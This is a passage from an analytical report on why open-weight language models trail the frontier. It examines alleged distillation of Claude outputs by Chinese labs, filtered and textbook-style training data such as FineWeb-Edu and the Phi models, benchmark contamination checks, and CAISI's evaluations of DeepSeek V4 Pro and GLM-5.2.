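The alleged volumes are large enough to matter. If each exchange has about 10,000 tokens, as Ho assumes, following the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, MiniMax would have collected 130 billion tokens, Moonshot 34 billion and DeepSeek 1.5 billion. By comparison, the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs needed about 4 billion. But a model's initial training uses trillions of tokens, so the collected exchanges could only have shaped the later stages of training.

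The claim that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning needs qualifying. In *Open models recap*, a podcast from July 2026, Lambert argues that a closed model is too slow and expensive to grade a large training run, which can involve 20 to 40 million attempts. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would cover less than 1 percent of that, but they would be enough to train a separate grading model. For R1, DeepSeek trained one such model on 66,000 pairs of answers and another on 106,000 labelled examples.

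The dispute became political after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, science and technology adviser to President Trump, accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation of Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). AI researchers objected that officials had given no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). China also rejected the claims and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*).

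Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to train a frontier model in about two weeks. The SemiAnalysis figures for Claude Mythos and Fable 5 imply that Fable 5 came out around 9 June, which would leave about five weeks. Either period is too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch but long enough to add a round of fine-tuning at the end, given that s1 took 26 minutes to fine-tune and MiniMax allegedly switched to a new teacher within a day. Moonshot could also have trained K3 on outputs from earlier Claude models.

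K3's scores suggest that it didn't simply copy those earlier models. On Moonshot's own benchmarks, K3 generally beats Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but trails Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The models trained on R1's outputs all scored below R1. If the only Claude outputs used to train K3 came from Opus 4.8 and older models, those outputs alone would be unlikely to have taken it past Opus 4.8. The public evidence therefore doesn't settle whether Moonshot trained K3 on Fable 5's outputs. Even if it did, the two or five weeks available limit how much of K3's ability could have come from Fable 5.

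In September, Anthropic also accused Chinese laboratories of passing customers' prompts to Claude and presenting the replies as their own models' work, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. If a company did this during an outside evaluation, the score would partly reflect Claude's performance. An evaluator can rule that out by running the downloaded weights independently.

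Epoch AI also mentions comparisons of the words and phrases that different models overuse, which suggest that DeepSeek's models moved from OpenAI-like text to Gemini-like text. But similar wording doesn't prove deliberate distillation, because people post so much model output on the web that any developer can collect it by accident.

### How much of the lag distillation explains

Distillation can almost remove a small model's delay behind a larger open-weight model, but only up to a certain score. In Epoch AI's data, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B passed 60 percent on GPQA Diamond eight weeks before LG's EXAONE-Deep models. Those were the next small models to pass it, apart from s1.1, which was also trained on a stronger model's outputs. Distillation therefore let small models pass 60 percent about eight weeks sooner, or more if LG also used another model's outputs. The models distilled from R1 did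 not reach 70 percent, and small models first did so almost six months after R1.

Small models can catch up this way without secret access to closed models. R1 is open-weight, so developers could still train small models on the outputs of larger ones even if closed companies blocked every competitor.

Among open-weight models of any size, R1 is the best evidence that a developer can catch up without a closed model's reasoning. DeepSeek first built R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3's base model, with no worked examples and a reward that checked only the final answer and its format. R1-Zero scored 75.8 percent on GPQA Diamond, higher than R1 and about level with OpenAI's o1. The base model's training data may have included other models' outputs from the web, but DeepSeek did not need o1's hidden reasoning to reach a similar score.

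DeepSeek did know that such a model was possible. Epoch AI's article counts the copying of ideas as a separate cause of catch-up and gives an example from biology. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, working from a general description of its design. The team's system, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3 percent on a standard test, compared with 90.2 for AlphaFold 2. The seven-month delay is similar to the lags between language models, and the team hadn't trained on AlphaFold 2's outputs.

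Lambert argues that distillation matters less than it did a few years ago because developers now put more of their effort into reinforcement learning. He thinks a closed model's outputs mainly help a developer get started in a new field and gain a few months there. He and his guest, Florian Brand, who works on open models at the company Prime Intellect, both favour open models, so they have reasons to play down distillation's effect. But they make the strong point that anyone can train on the outputs of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, yet few developers have matched either model.

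It's also unclear whether a stronger teacher makes a better student. Lambert reports that many researchers have tried replacing older teachers with newer ones without finding a consistent benefit, and that the best open set of reasoning examples still comes from QwQ-32B, an old 32-billion-parameter model. By contrast, switching from Gemini's reasoning to R1's raised s1's score on GPQA Diamond by 4 points, but that is about eight questions, too few to settle the matter.

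Distillation can shorten the lag but can't end it, because a developer has to wait for the leading model to appear, then collect its answers, train on them and test the result. If reproducing the model requires a new training run, that run alone may take about three months, in Epoch AI's example. To surpass the leading model, the developer needs to do its own reinforcement learning or use a better base model, which can come from better training data such as textbook-style text written by other models.

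Ho's estimate of four to eleven months is therefore best read as the gain from having any good teacher model. The gain from secret access to the newest closed model is probably closer to Lambert's few months, and most of it is in the particular skills the follower collects.

### What restricted access would reveal

To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of the same base model with the same reinforcement learning, after fine-tuning one on the latest closed model's reasoning and the other on an older open-weight model's. Dividing the difference in final scores by the rate of frontier progress would give the number of months gained by using the closed model's reasoning. Brand doubts that a lab with the necessary data would publish such a test, since it would have to reveal how it extracted the reasoning from the closed model.

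Models that companies keep from the general public offer a natural experiment. If the catch-up comes mostly from closed models' outputs, open-weight models should take longer to match a restricted model than a public one of the same ability. If it comes mostly from developers' own training and copied ideas, the two delays should be about equal.

Claude Mythos Preview is a possible test case because Anthropic did not make it available to everyone. Kimi K3.1 Pro probably passed its level after about seven months, near the top of the 3.3-to-7.5-month range for other recent open-weight leaders on the ECI. The distillation explanation predicts a longer delay, but this is only one model, and the match relies on comparing two indexes. Anthropic also released the related Fable 5 to the public partway through those seven months, so Moonshot may have been able to train on a similar model's outputs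 for much of that time.

A sudden loss of access would be more informative. After its February accusations, Anthropic described new detection systems, stricter account checks and changes meant to make Claude's outputs less useful for training a student model. Moonshot still released K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in the autumn, and its lag at release on the Progress Index did not increase. This is evidence that Moonshot didn't depend heavily on Claude only if the measures worked, and the July accusation implies that US officials think they didn't. To interpret a case like this, researchers would need to know when each company actually lost access and compare its next releases with those of a company that kept it.

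## Working out how much comes from filtered and textbook-style data

Better training text lets a small model reach a given exam score with several times less compute, and much of this gain doesn't depend on access to the newest closed models. Besides fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's reasoning at the end of training, developers can improve the trillions of tokens it learns from earlier. They can filter web pages for the most instructive ones, or have a model write new text that resembles textbooks and exercises.

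Leading companies use these methods too, so better data doesn't automatically bring open-weight models closer to closed ones. It most clearly helps small models, which can reach an old frontier score without adding parameters. It also helps open-weight developers when somebody publishes a recipe that companies had kept secret. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) set out to publish such a recipe for filtering in *The FineWeb Datasets*.

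### Keeping the most educational web pages

Their starting point was FineWeb, a cleaned collection of 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They then selected a smaller collection, FineWeb-Edu, in four steps:

1. Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct graded 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The instructions told it to focus on knowledge at the level of primary and middle school, so that it wouldn't favor highly technical pages such as research abstracts.
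2. The researchers trained a small classifier on 410,000 of these grades. It converts a page into a list of numbers that represent its content and predicts the grade from them.
3. They checked the classifier against the other 50,000 grades. At a cut-off of 3, its F1 score was 82 percent. This measure falls if the classifier selects bad pages or misses good ones.
4. The classifier graded all of FineWeb, and the researchers kept the pages with a grade of 3 or more.

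The classifier makes it practical to process all 15 trillion tokens, which took 6,000 hours of computing time on data-centre chips. Assuming two operations per parameter per token, the 70-billion-parameter model would have needed about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, almost as many as Google used to train PaLM.

FineWeb-Edu contains 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9 percent of the original. *GneissWeb* (2025), a paper on another filtered collection, reports that a cut-off of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion tokens, or 36 percent.

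To measure the effect, Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each collection. The model trained on FineWeb scored 33 percent on MMLU and 46 percent on ARC, a set of school science questions. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37 and 57 percent. Since guessing gives 25 percent on MMLU, the margin over guessing there grew by half, from 8 points to 12.

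The filter also has drawbacks. The classifier favors pages about education and history and removes many about business, law, entertainment and travel. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code, but worse at social media and ordinary web text. Penedo and colleagues chose the cut-off of 3 as a compromise between exam scores and tests such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene.

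### Comparing filters with everything else fixed

Developers usually change the data, the model design and the amount of training at once, so it is hard to tell what caused an improvement. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) kept the design and training recipe the same and changed only the data. They drew the data from a pool of 240 trillion tokens and tested the resulting models on up to 53 tasks.

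One study compared seven filters using models with 1.4 billion parameters. It measured each model's average score over 22 tasks, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100. Basic cleaning alone gave 27.5. Adding a filter that selected pages by how many other pages link to them gave 26.1, while asking a language model whether each page was useful gave 28.6. The best filter, a simple classifier based on words and pairs of words, gave 30.2.

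The examples used to teach the classifier what good text looks like mattered more. In tests with 7-billion-parameter models, using Wikipedia pages as examples gave an average score of 35.7. Using a mixture of written instructions with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms gave 41.0. The best filter therefore selects text that resembles a clear answer to a question, which is also what most exams ask for.

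Li and colleagues kept the 10 percent of pages that their filter ranked highest and compared the result with FineWeb-Edu. After training on about 280 billion tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.8 percent on MMLU with their data and 37.3 percent with FineWeb-Edu. That gap exaggerates the difference in quality, because MMLU scores rise steeply once a model starts to do better than guessing. With half as many tokens, their data gave 38.3 percent, so their filter had roughly the same effect as doubling the training data.

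The saving compared with older models is larger. Meta's Llama 2-7B, from July 2023, scored 45.8 percent on MMLU after training on 2 trillion tokens. The model trained on 280 billion filtered tokens beat it by 5 points with a seventh of the compute, and it came within half a point of Llama 2 on the 22-task average. At Epoch AI's estimate of a sixfold yearly improvement in efficiency, a sevenfold saving is worth about 13 months:

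ln 7 / ln 6 = 1.09 years

Both models use a standard design, so most of this saving probably comes from the training text. But Llama 2 is a weak baseline, since Mistral 7B passed 60 percent on MMLU only two months after its release.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, made up of the filtered data and added code and mathematics, scored 63.7 percent on MMLU. LLaMA-65B had scored 63.4 percent 16 months earlier with nine times as many parameters and five times the training compute. Much of the reduction in the model size needed to pass 60 percent can therefore be achieved without synthetic textbooks. The reduction doesn't seem to come from leaked questions either, because when Li and colleagues removed text that matched MMLU questions and retrained an earlier version of the model, its score went from 51.8 to 52.7 percent.

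### Writing textbooks for a model

Microsoft's Phi models are the best-known attempt to go further and generate the training text. The first, phi-1, has 1.3 billion parameters and writes short programs in Python. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, trained it on three kinds of data:

- about 6 billion tokens of existing code, which they filtered with a classifier trained on GPT-4's grades
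- less than 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks written by GPT-3.5
- 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions, also by GPT-3.5, for a final round of training

The main difficulty was repetition. A model given the same request for a textbook many times will keep producing the most likely version, with the same ideas and examples. The researchers therefore gave GPT-3.5 a different topic and target audience each time. For the exercises, they varied the name of the function the student had to write. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) extended the method to common sense and general knowledge in phi-1.5, using 20,000 topics to generate about 20 billion tokens.

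The researchers measured the effect of each kind of data on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A smaller model with 350 million parameters scored 12.2 percent after training on unfiltered code, and 17.7 percent after less than half as many training steps on filtered code. Adding the textbooks raised the score to 20.1 percent. For phi-1, the largest gain came from the exercises, which raised its score from 29 to 50.6 percent. Filtering was also important for phi-1.5, since a version trained only on filtered web pages beat existing models of its size.

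By the time of phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from December 2024, most of the training tokens came from a model. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, list the sources:

| Source | Share of training | Different tokens | Times repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Rewritten web pages | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Filtered web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
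| Code, partly synthetic | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Papers, books and similar | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

At least 55 percent of the training therefore used model-written text. The Phi-3 models, including the Phi-3-mini that passed 60 percent on MMLU, had been trained mostly on filtered web pages, with a switch to mainly synthetic text only in a second phase.

The researchers also changed how they avoided repetition. They started with passages from real web pages, books and code, and had a model turn these into exercises, discussions or worked reasoning. The model then criticised and revised its own drafts. They also collected questions from websites, had a model answer each one several times, and dropped questions on which all the answers agreed (too easy) or none did (too hard or unclear). For the rest, they used the most common answer. Where possible, they ran generated code to check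 that it worked.

### What synthetic text adds and what it loses

The phi-4 experiments repeatedly show the same trade-off. More synthetic text raises scores on reasoning and exam questions, while more ordinary web text raises scores on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge. The table gives changes in percentage points. MATH is a set of competition math problems.

| Training text tested | Compared with | MMLU | MATH | TriviaQA |
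|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | Phi-3-medium | +0.8 | +4.9 | −14.8 |
| Synthetic and rewritten web | Phi-3-medium | +0.3 | +8.1 | −7.7 |
| Mostly synthetic | phi-4's mixture | +3.3 | +4.0 | −3.0 |
| Mostly synthetic and filtered web | phi-4's mixture | −0.6 | −0.7 | +6.9 |

In another test, repeating synthetic text 12 times gave higher MMLU scores than repeating it four times and using new web pages for the rest of training. Abdin and colleagues still kept some web text in the final mixture, because models trained only on synthetic data did worse on factual questions and hallucinated more.

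The finished phi-4 outscored GPT-4o, which Abdin and colleagues call its teacher, by 56.1 to 50.6 percent on GPQA Diamond and by 80.4 to 74.6 percent on MATH. A student model can outscore its teacher because majority votes and code checks remove many of the teacher's mistakes, leaving text that is more accurate than the teacher's typical answer.

But the training text doesn't explain phi-4's whole lead over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a lead of only about 11 questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, phi-4 scored 47.3 percent, below GPT-4o. It moved ahead only after further training on pairs of better and worse answers. In one stage, the researchers searched for single words that sharply changed a solution's chance of reaching the correct answer, then trained the model to choose the better word. This stage relied on known correct answers, and more than half of its examples were multiple-choice questions.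 On MATH, phi-4 was ahead of GPT-4o before this further training.

Factual recall shows the opposite pattern. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts such as the winning margin in a 1906 by-election, phi-4 scored 3.0 and GPT-4o scored 39.4. Even the older Phi-3 model of the same size scored 7.6. Abdin and colleagues object that the scoring penalises phi-4 for declining to answer questions beyond its knowledge, which they had trained it to do, and that its score was higher before that training. This explains the drop from Phi-3 better than the 36-point gap to GPT-4o. The TriviaQA results avoid this problem because they come from before any chat training. At that stage, phi-4 was 10.3 points ahead of Phi-3-medium on MMLU-Pro and 8.9 ahead on MATH, but 0.7 behind on TriviaQA.

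Part of the reason is that generated solutions build up to the answer step by step, like the written reasoning used in distillation. A person may work out a mathematics problem on paper and then begin the written solution with the answer, which a model can't easily predict. Generated exercises also look like exam questions and answers, which makes it easier for a model to use what it has learned on an exam.

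Textbook-style data doesn't help models learn rare facts in the same way. A generated textbook covers the main ideas of a subject many times in different words but seldom mentions details such as a minor by-election. If a fact appears on only a few web pages and a developer replaces those pages with textbooks, the model can't learn it. This fits the earlier finding that new small models recall about as many obscure facts as old ones of the same size.

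### Did the test questions leak into the textbooks?

A model that writes exercises may have seen the test and could reproduce its questions in new words. This concern is most serious for phi-1, whose score jumped after training on 880,000 exercises in the same format as HumanEval. Gunasekar and colleagues looked for 13-word sequences that appeared in both the exercises and HumanEval. They found four and judged them all to be coincidences.

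Because that check would miss reworded questions, the researchers also searched for exercises whose code or meaning was close to a HumanEval problem, removed them and trained phi-1 again. The table shows the result of removing the closest matches, about 42,500 exercises. StarCoder is an open-weight programming model with 15.5 billion parameters.

| HumanEval problems | Number | phi-1 | phi-1 without the close matches | StarCoder |
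|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a close match in the exercises | 71 | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| Without one | 93 | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| All | 164 | 50.6% | 50.6% | 41.5% |

The total didn't change, so phi-1 hadn't simply copied answers from near-identical exercises. When the researchers defined a match more loosely and removed 354,000 exercises, the score fell to 45.1 percent, only six problems above StarCoder's 41.5 percent.

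In the same results, however, phi-1's entire lead over StarCoder came from problems that resembled the exercises. The two models did about equally well on problems without a close match. The problems that resembled the exercises are probably common and fairly easy types, since StarCoder also did much better on them than on the others.

A test on new questions suggests the same thing. A separate team that had not seen the exercises wrote 50 unusual problems, and GPT-4 graded the solutions with partial credit. StarCoder scored 51 percent, up from 34 on HumanEval without special prompting. Four other models, including phi-1 before it was trained on the exercises, also scored higher on the new problems. The two models trained on the exercises did not improve. One of them, the final phi-1, scored 52 percent. Gunasekar and colleagues describe this as significantly better than StarCoder, but the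 lead was one point, down from 17 on HumanEval.

Matching StarCoder was still impressive, because phi-1 has a twelfth of the parameters and used about 1/230 of the training compute, not counting the compute behind GPT-3.5. The exercises seem to have made a small Python model about as good as a much larger general programming model, and HumanEval seems to have made it look better than that.

Abdin and colleagues checked phi-4's training data for overlap with about 20 tests, including MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MedQA. They removed any text that shared 13 words in a row with a test question, except for common phrases, and then compared runs of seven words to catch partial copies. In one example, a training question about rowers in a boat asked how many there were, while the test version asked for the weight of a new rower. They acknowledge that this method can miss reworded questions, and much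 of phi-4's training text is reworded material.

The Phi-4 Technical Report best addresses the concern about leaked answers by testing the model on questions that didn't exist when its training data was collected. In November 2024, the American Mathematics Competitions published 78 new problems for school pupils. All three final versions of phi-4 scored above 89 out of 150, compared with about 30 for guessing, and the released version beat much larger models. This is strong evidence that phi-4's result on MATH is not due to leaked answers.

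It doesn't show whether the training text was aimed at this kind of test, because new competition problems resemble old ones. It also provides no evidence about science or medicine. Phi-4 beats its teacher, GPT-4o, on GPQA Diamond and MATH, but trails it by 16 points (56.2 to 72.4) on PhiBench, a broader, private set of original tasks. Microsoft's own team wrote PhiBench and used it to guide phi-4's development.

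### Open replications and rewritten web pages

Microsoft published the Phi models but not their training data, so others tried to reproduce the method openly. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) credits Hugging Face's Cosmopedia as the first open replication. Cosmopedia has 25 billion tokens of textbooks, stories and similar text, written by the open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B. Hugging Face also built SmolLM2, a fully open family of small models with up to 1.7 billion parameters.

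Cosmopedia didn't match Phi's success when tested alone. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained identical models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens from different collections. Cosmopedia averaged 10.3 across 12 tests, and the filtered web pages from DataComp-LM averaged 13.8. Later synthetic collections have improved on Cosmopedia. The QVAC collection contains 191 billion tokens of generated science and technology text at three levels of difficulty, and its developers report large gains over a newer version of Cosmopedia on ARC, GPQA and the science part of MMLU.

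Rewriting existing pages has become a common alternative to writing textbooks from scratch. A model keeps the facts on the page and changes only how they are presented. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), from the chip company Nvidia, is the largest early example, with about 2 trillion rewritten tokens. It uses several prompts, including one that turns a page into varied questions and answers and one that rewrites it in the style of Wikipedia.

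Niklaus and colleagues compared these instructions under equal conditions, mixing each kind of rewritten text half and half with filtered web pages:

| Instruction | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mathematics problem with a worked solution | 15.3 |
| Table with a question and answer | 14.8 |
| Varied questions and answers (Nemotron-CC) | 14.6 |
| Step-by-step tutorial | 14.3 |
| No rewriting, best filtered web pages | 13.8 |
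| Wikipedia style (Nemotron-CC) | 13.1 |
| Textbook-like passages of facts (Nemotron-CC) | 11.8 |

Turning a page into problems, tables or questions helped, but changing only its style didn't. DatologyAI had reported in *BeyondWeb* (2025) that its rewriting beat Nvidia's by 2 to 3 points for models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In the later comparison, text produced with two of DatologyAI's simpler instructions, to continue a page and to summarise it, did no better than filtered web pages. The company sells data curation and combines several methods, so its advantage may come from other parts of the process.

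Much of the gain from rewriting comes from tests that resemble the new format. With the best generating model, the table format raised the score on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, by 18.7 points. That alone raises the average by about 1.6 points, roughly half of the typical gain with that generator. Scores on HellaSwag and on a test of everyday physical knowledge were lower than those for filtered web pages. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better training data with data that match a benchmark's format.

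They also found that fewer documents overlapped with test questions in the rewritten text (735 per billion tokens) than in the original pages (841). This is weak evidence that the rewritten text contains fewer test questions, because the check looks for matching wording, which rewriting changes even if the question and its answer remain.

### When synthetic data help

The largest controlled study of synthetic data measured loss on ordinary text instead of exam scores. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on natural web pages, rewritten pages, generated textbooks and mixtures of them. Replacing a third of the natural pages with rewritten ones let a model reach the same loss 5 to 10 times faster on large datasets. But the natural pages were unfiltered, so filtering alone would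 probably give part of that speedup.

Training on rewritten pages alone was no faster than training on web pages, and training on textbooks alone was clearly worse. Textbooks helped only when they made up a minority of the training data. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds never did. For small models trained on little data, the best share of textbooks was below 5 percent.

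These results seem to conflict with the success of phi-4, which trained on far more synthetic text, but the different measures probably explain much of the conflict. Kang and colleagues found that about 30 percent rewritten text gave the lowest loss on a wide range of writing. Niklaus and colleagues, who used exam-like tests, got the best results with 60 to 80 percent. The comparison isn't exact, because they also started from better web pages and used different instructions. Still, one would expect a difference in this direction if synthetic text helps a model more with exams than with other kinds of writing.

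In both studies, mixing synthetic text with ordinary web pages worked better than using synthetic text alone. In the 2026 comparison, the average score for tutorials fell from 14.3 to 12.3 without the web pages. The exception was mathematics problems, which did almost as well alone.

How training text is arranged can matter as much as what it contains. In *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), a team at the Chinese company Tencent generated 686,000 complete textbooks and used them in place of real books in a late stage of training. Average scores rose by 1.09 points. When the team used the same text but treated each section as a separate document, the average was 1.02 points lower than with whole textbooks. Almost all of the gain therefore came from keeping related sections together rather than from the generated text itself.

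A stronger model doesn't necessarily write better training data. In the 2025 study, text rewritten by a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was better than text from one with 3 billion, but increasing the size to 70 billion brought no further improvement. The 2026 comparison found that about 1 billion parameters was enough. Among models of roughly that size, SmolLM2 was the best generator, although only 68 percent of the mathematics problems sampled from it had complete solutions. Alibaba's Qwen3 followed the instructions every time, but its text was so uniform that models trained on it learned less.

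Rewriting differs from distilling a closed model's reasoning because the original page supplies the knowledge, so the model that rewrites it doesn't need to know more than the student. Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2 to produce 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 hours of computing time on data-centre chips. An earlier project needed more than 20 times as much computing time to produce 400 billion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model. An open-weight developer who lost all access to closed models could still rewrite pages this way. Neither study tested harder material, such as the multi-step reasoning exercises behind phi-4, which may still need a strong teacher.

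## Checking whether an equal score means equal ability

Two models with nearly the same exam score can differ widely in their other abilities. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2025) tested Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking alongside several other models. Some of the results are below. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix reported faults in real software.

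| Model | Release | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 87.5% | 72.6% | 25.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 89.0% | 81.3% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 89.0% | 79.3% | 54.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 89.3% | 83.8% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 89.8% | 86.9% | 63.0% |

The original R1 scored only 2.3 points below GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, even though GPT-5 was released seven months later. But GPT-5 fixed two and a half times as many faults on SWE-bench Verified. Between R1 and V3.1, DeepSeek more than doubled its SWE-bench Verified score, and almost none of that progress showed up in its MMLU-Pro score, which rose by a point and a half.

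An exam on which strong models all score near the maximum, like MMLU-Pro, hides differences between them. A model may also have seen the questions during training, lack facts that the exam doesn't test, or have trained mostly on exam-like problems. Each of these makes the measured lag too short, and each needs a different check.

### New questions of the same kind

Outsiders can rarely search a company's training text for leaked test questions, so they write new questions of the same type and difficulty and test models on both the old and new sets. A model that has memorised answers to the old questions will do worse on the new ones.

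The classic example is GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 school mathematics problems that people wrote, without help from a language model, to match the popular public set GSM8K. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI described it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size, while the leading closed models showed little or no drop. Models more likely to reproduce the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops.

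A score that is too high brings a follower's threshold crossings forward:

months gained = extra points / points that followers gain per month

On GPQA Diamond, the top score among models that can run on a single graphics card rose from 47 to 74 percent in the ten months to July 2025, or 2.7 points a month. At that pace, an 8-point boost would shorten the measured lag by about three months.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) made a similar replacement for MMLU, called *MMLU-CF*. They gathered questions from a wider range of sources, reworded them, shuffled the answer options and kept the test set private. GPT-4o scored 73.4 percent, compared with about 88 on the original. The new questions may be harder, so memorisation doesn't necessarily account for the whole drop of about 15 points. A drop is evidence of contamination only if the two sets are equally difficult, or if one model drops much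 more than another of similar ability.

Matching difficulty is still a problem in newer checks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the 23 October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had tested models on the strategy video game Slay the Spire and its 2026 sequel. Models know a lot about the original, which is almost ten years old. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17 percent of its runs in the original and 35 percent in the sequel, so it wasn't relying only on remembered advice. But the sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's, so the comparison can't show how much prior knowledge helped.

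Small models lost more points than larger ones on the newer medical questions in MedBullets. The same happened when Artificial Analysis moved its index towards private tests. Claude Opus 5.5's score didn't change, while Kimi K3.1 Pro lost 9 points and Qwen3.8 27B lost 32. A harder set of tests would produce the same pattern even if no questions had leaked, since it separates models that scored about the same on an easier set. The cause hardly matters to someone choosing a model, because either way Qwen3.8 27B was much further from the frontier than its August score suggested.

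### Recalling facts without answer options

Small models fall furthest behind when they have to recall a fact. OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) tests this with 4,326 short questions that each have one correct answer. Guessing rarely helps because there are no answer options to choose from. The table combines results from DeepSeek's R1 report and Microsoft's phi-4 report.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA |
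|---|---|---|
| o1 (closed) | 75.7% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (open-weight) | 71.5% | 30.1% |
| o1-mini (closed, light version) | 60.0% | 7.0% |
| phi-4 (open-weight, small) | 56.1% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 (closed) | 49.9% | 38.2% |

GPT-4o has the lowest score in the table on GPQA Diamond, the science exam, and the second-highest on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall. R1 beat it by almost 22 points on GPQA Diamond but still recalled fewer facts eight months after GPT-4o's release. R1 therefore lagged by more than eight months on SimpleQA, compared with 4.3 months behind o1-preview on GPQA Diamond. o1-mini's low SimpleQA score shows that poor factual recall is mainly a weakness of small or light models, whether or not their weights are open.

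OpenAI chose SimpleQA questions that its own GPT-4 tended to get wrong, which probably puts OpenAI's models at a slight disadvantage. Some questions also had wrong reference answers or near-duplicates. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) removed these in *SimpleQA Verified*, a set of 1,000 questions with a better balance of topics. It is the better choice for new comparisons, but neither set measures how a model performs with a search engine, which is how many people would use a small model.

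Models of a fixed size may never catch up with the frontier on obscure facts, since Li found that new models recall about as many of them as old models of the same size. If that continues, a 30-billion-parameter model won't reach today's frontier in factual recall even in six years, although it may well match today's frontier on science exams.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

CAISI's later evaluations combine results on many kinds of task into a single lag. The method resembles the one behind the ECI, but it gives every question its own difficulty and leaves out the steepness of the curve. CAISI puts ability on a scale where 400 points equal a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. Cyber, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics count equally.

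DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, scored 800 on this scale, compared with 999 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. These scores imply that on a task V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 93 percent.

CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which came out eight months before it. On the tests DeepSeek chose, however, V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which came out about two months before it.

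| Test | Questions | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | Public | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (translating programs between languages) | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | Partly private | 46% | 63% | 79% |

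V4 Pro was roughly level with Opus 4.6 on the science and mathematics exams, 5 points behind on the public software test, and 16 to 17 points behind on the two tests whose questions developers couldn't download. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it didn't pick them because V4 Pro did badly on them.

Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, shows a similar split. Its developer placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, in December 2025. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 scored about the same on GPQA Diamond (91.4 and 90.9 percent), but GLM-5.2 scored much lower on PortBench (41.7 against 60.7). The 19-point difference is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

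CAISI is not fully disinterested. It says the Trump administration's AI plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and part of its job is to strengthen American leadership in AI. But it publishes its scores and settings, and its estimate of an eight-month lag for V4 Pro is close to the 8.5 months calculated from the ECI under a strict matching rule.

### Cyber, spatial and long tasks

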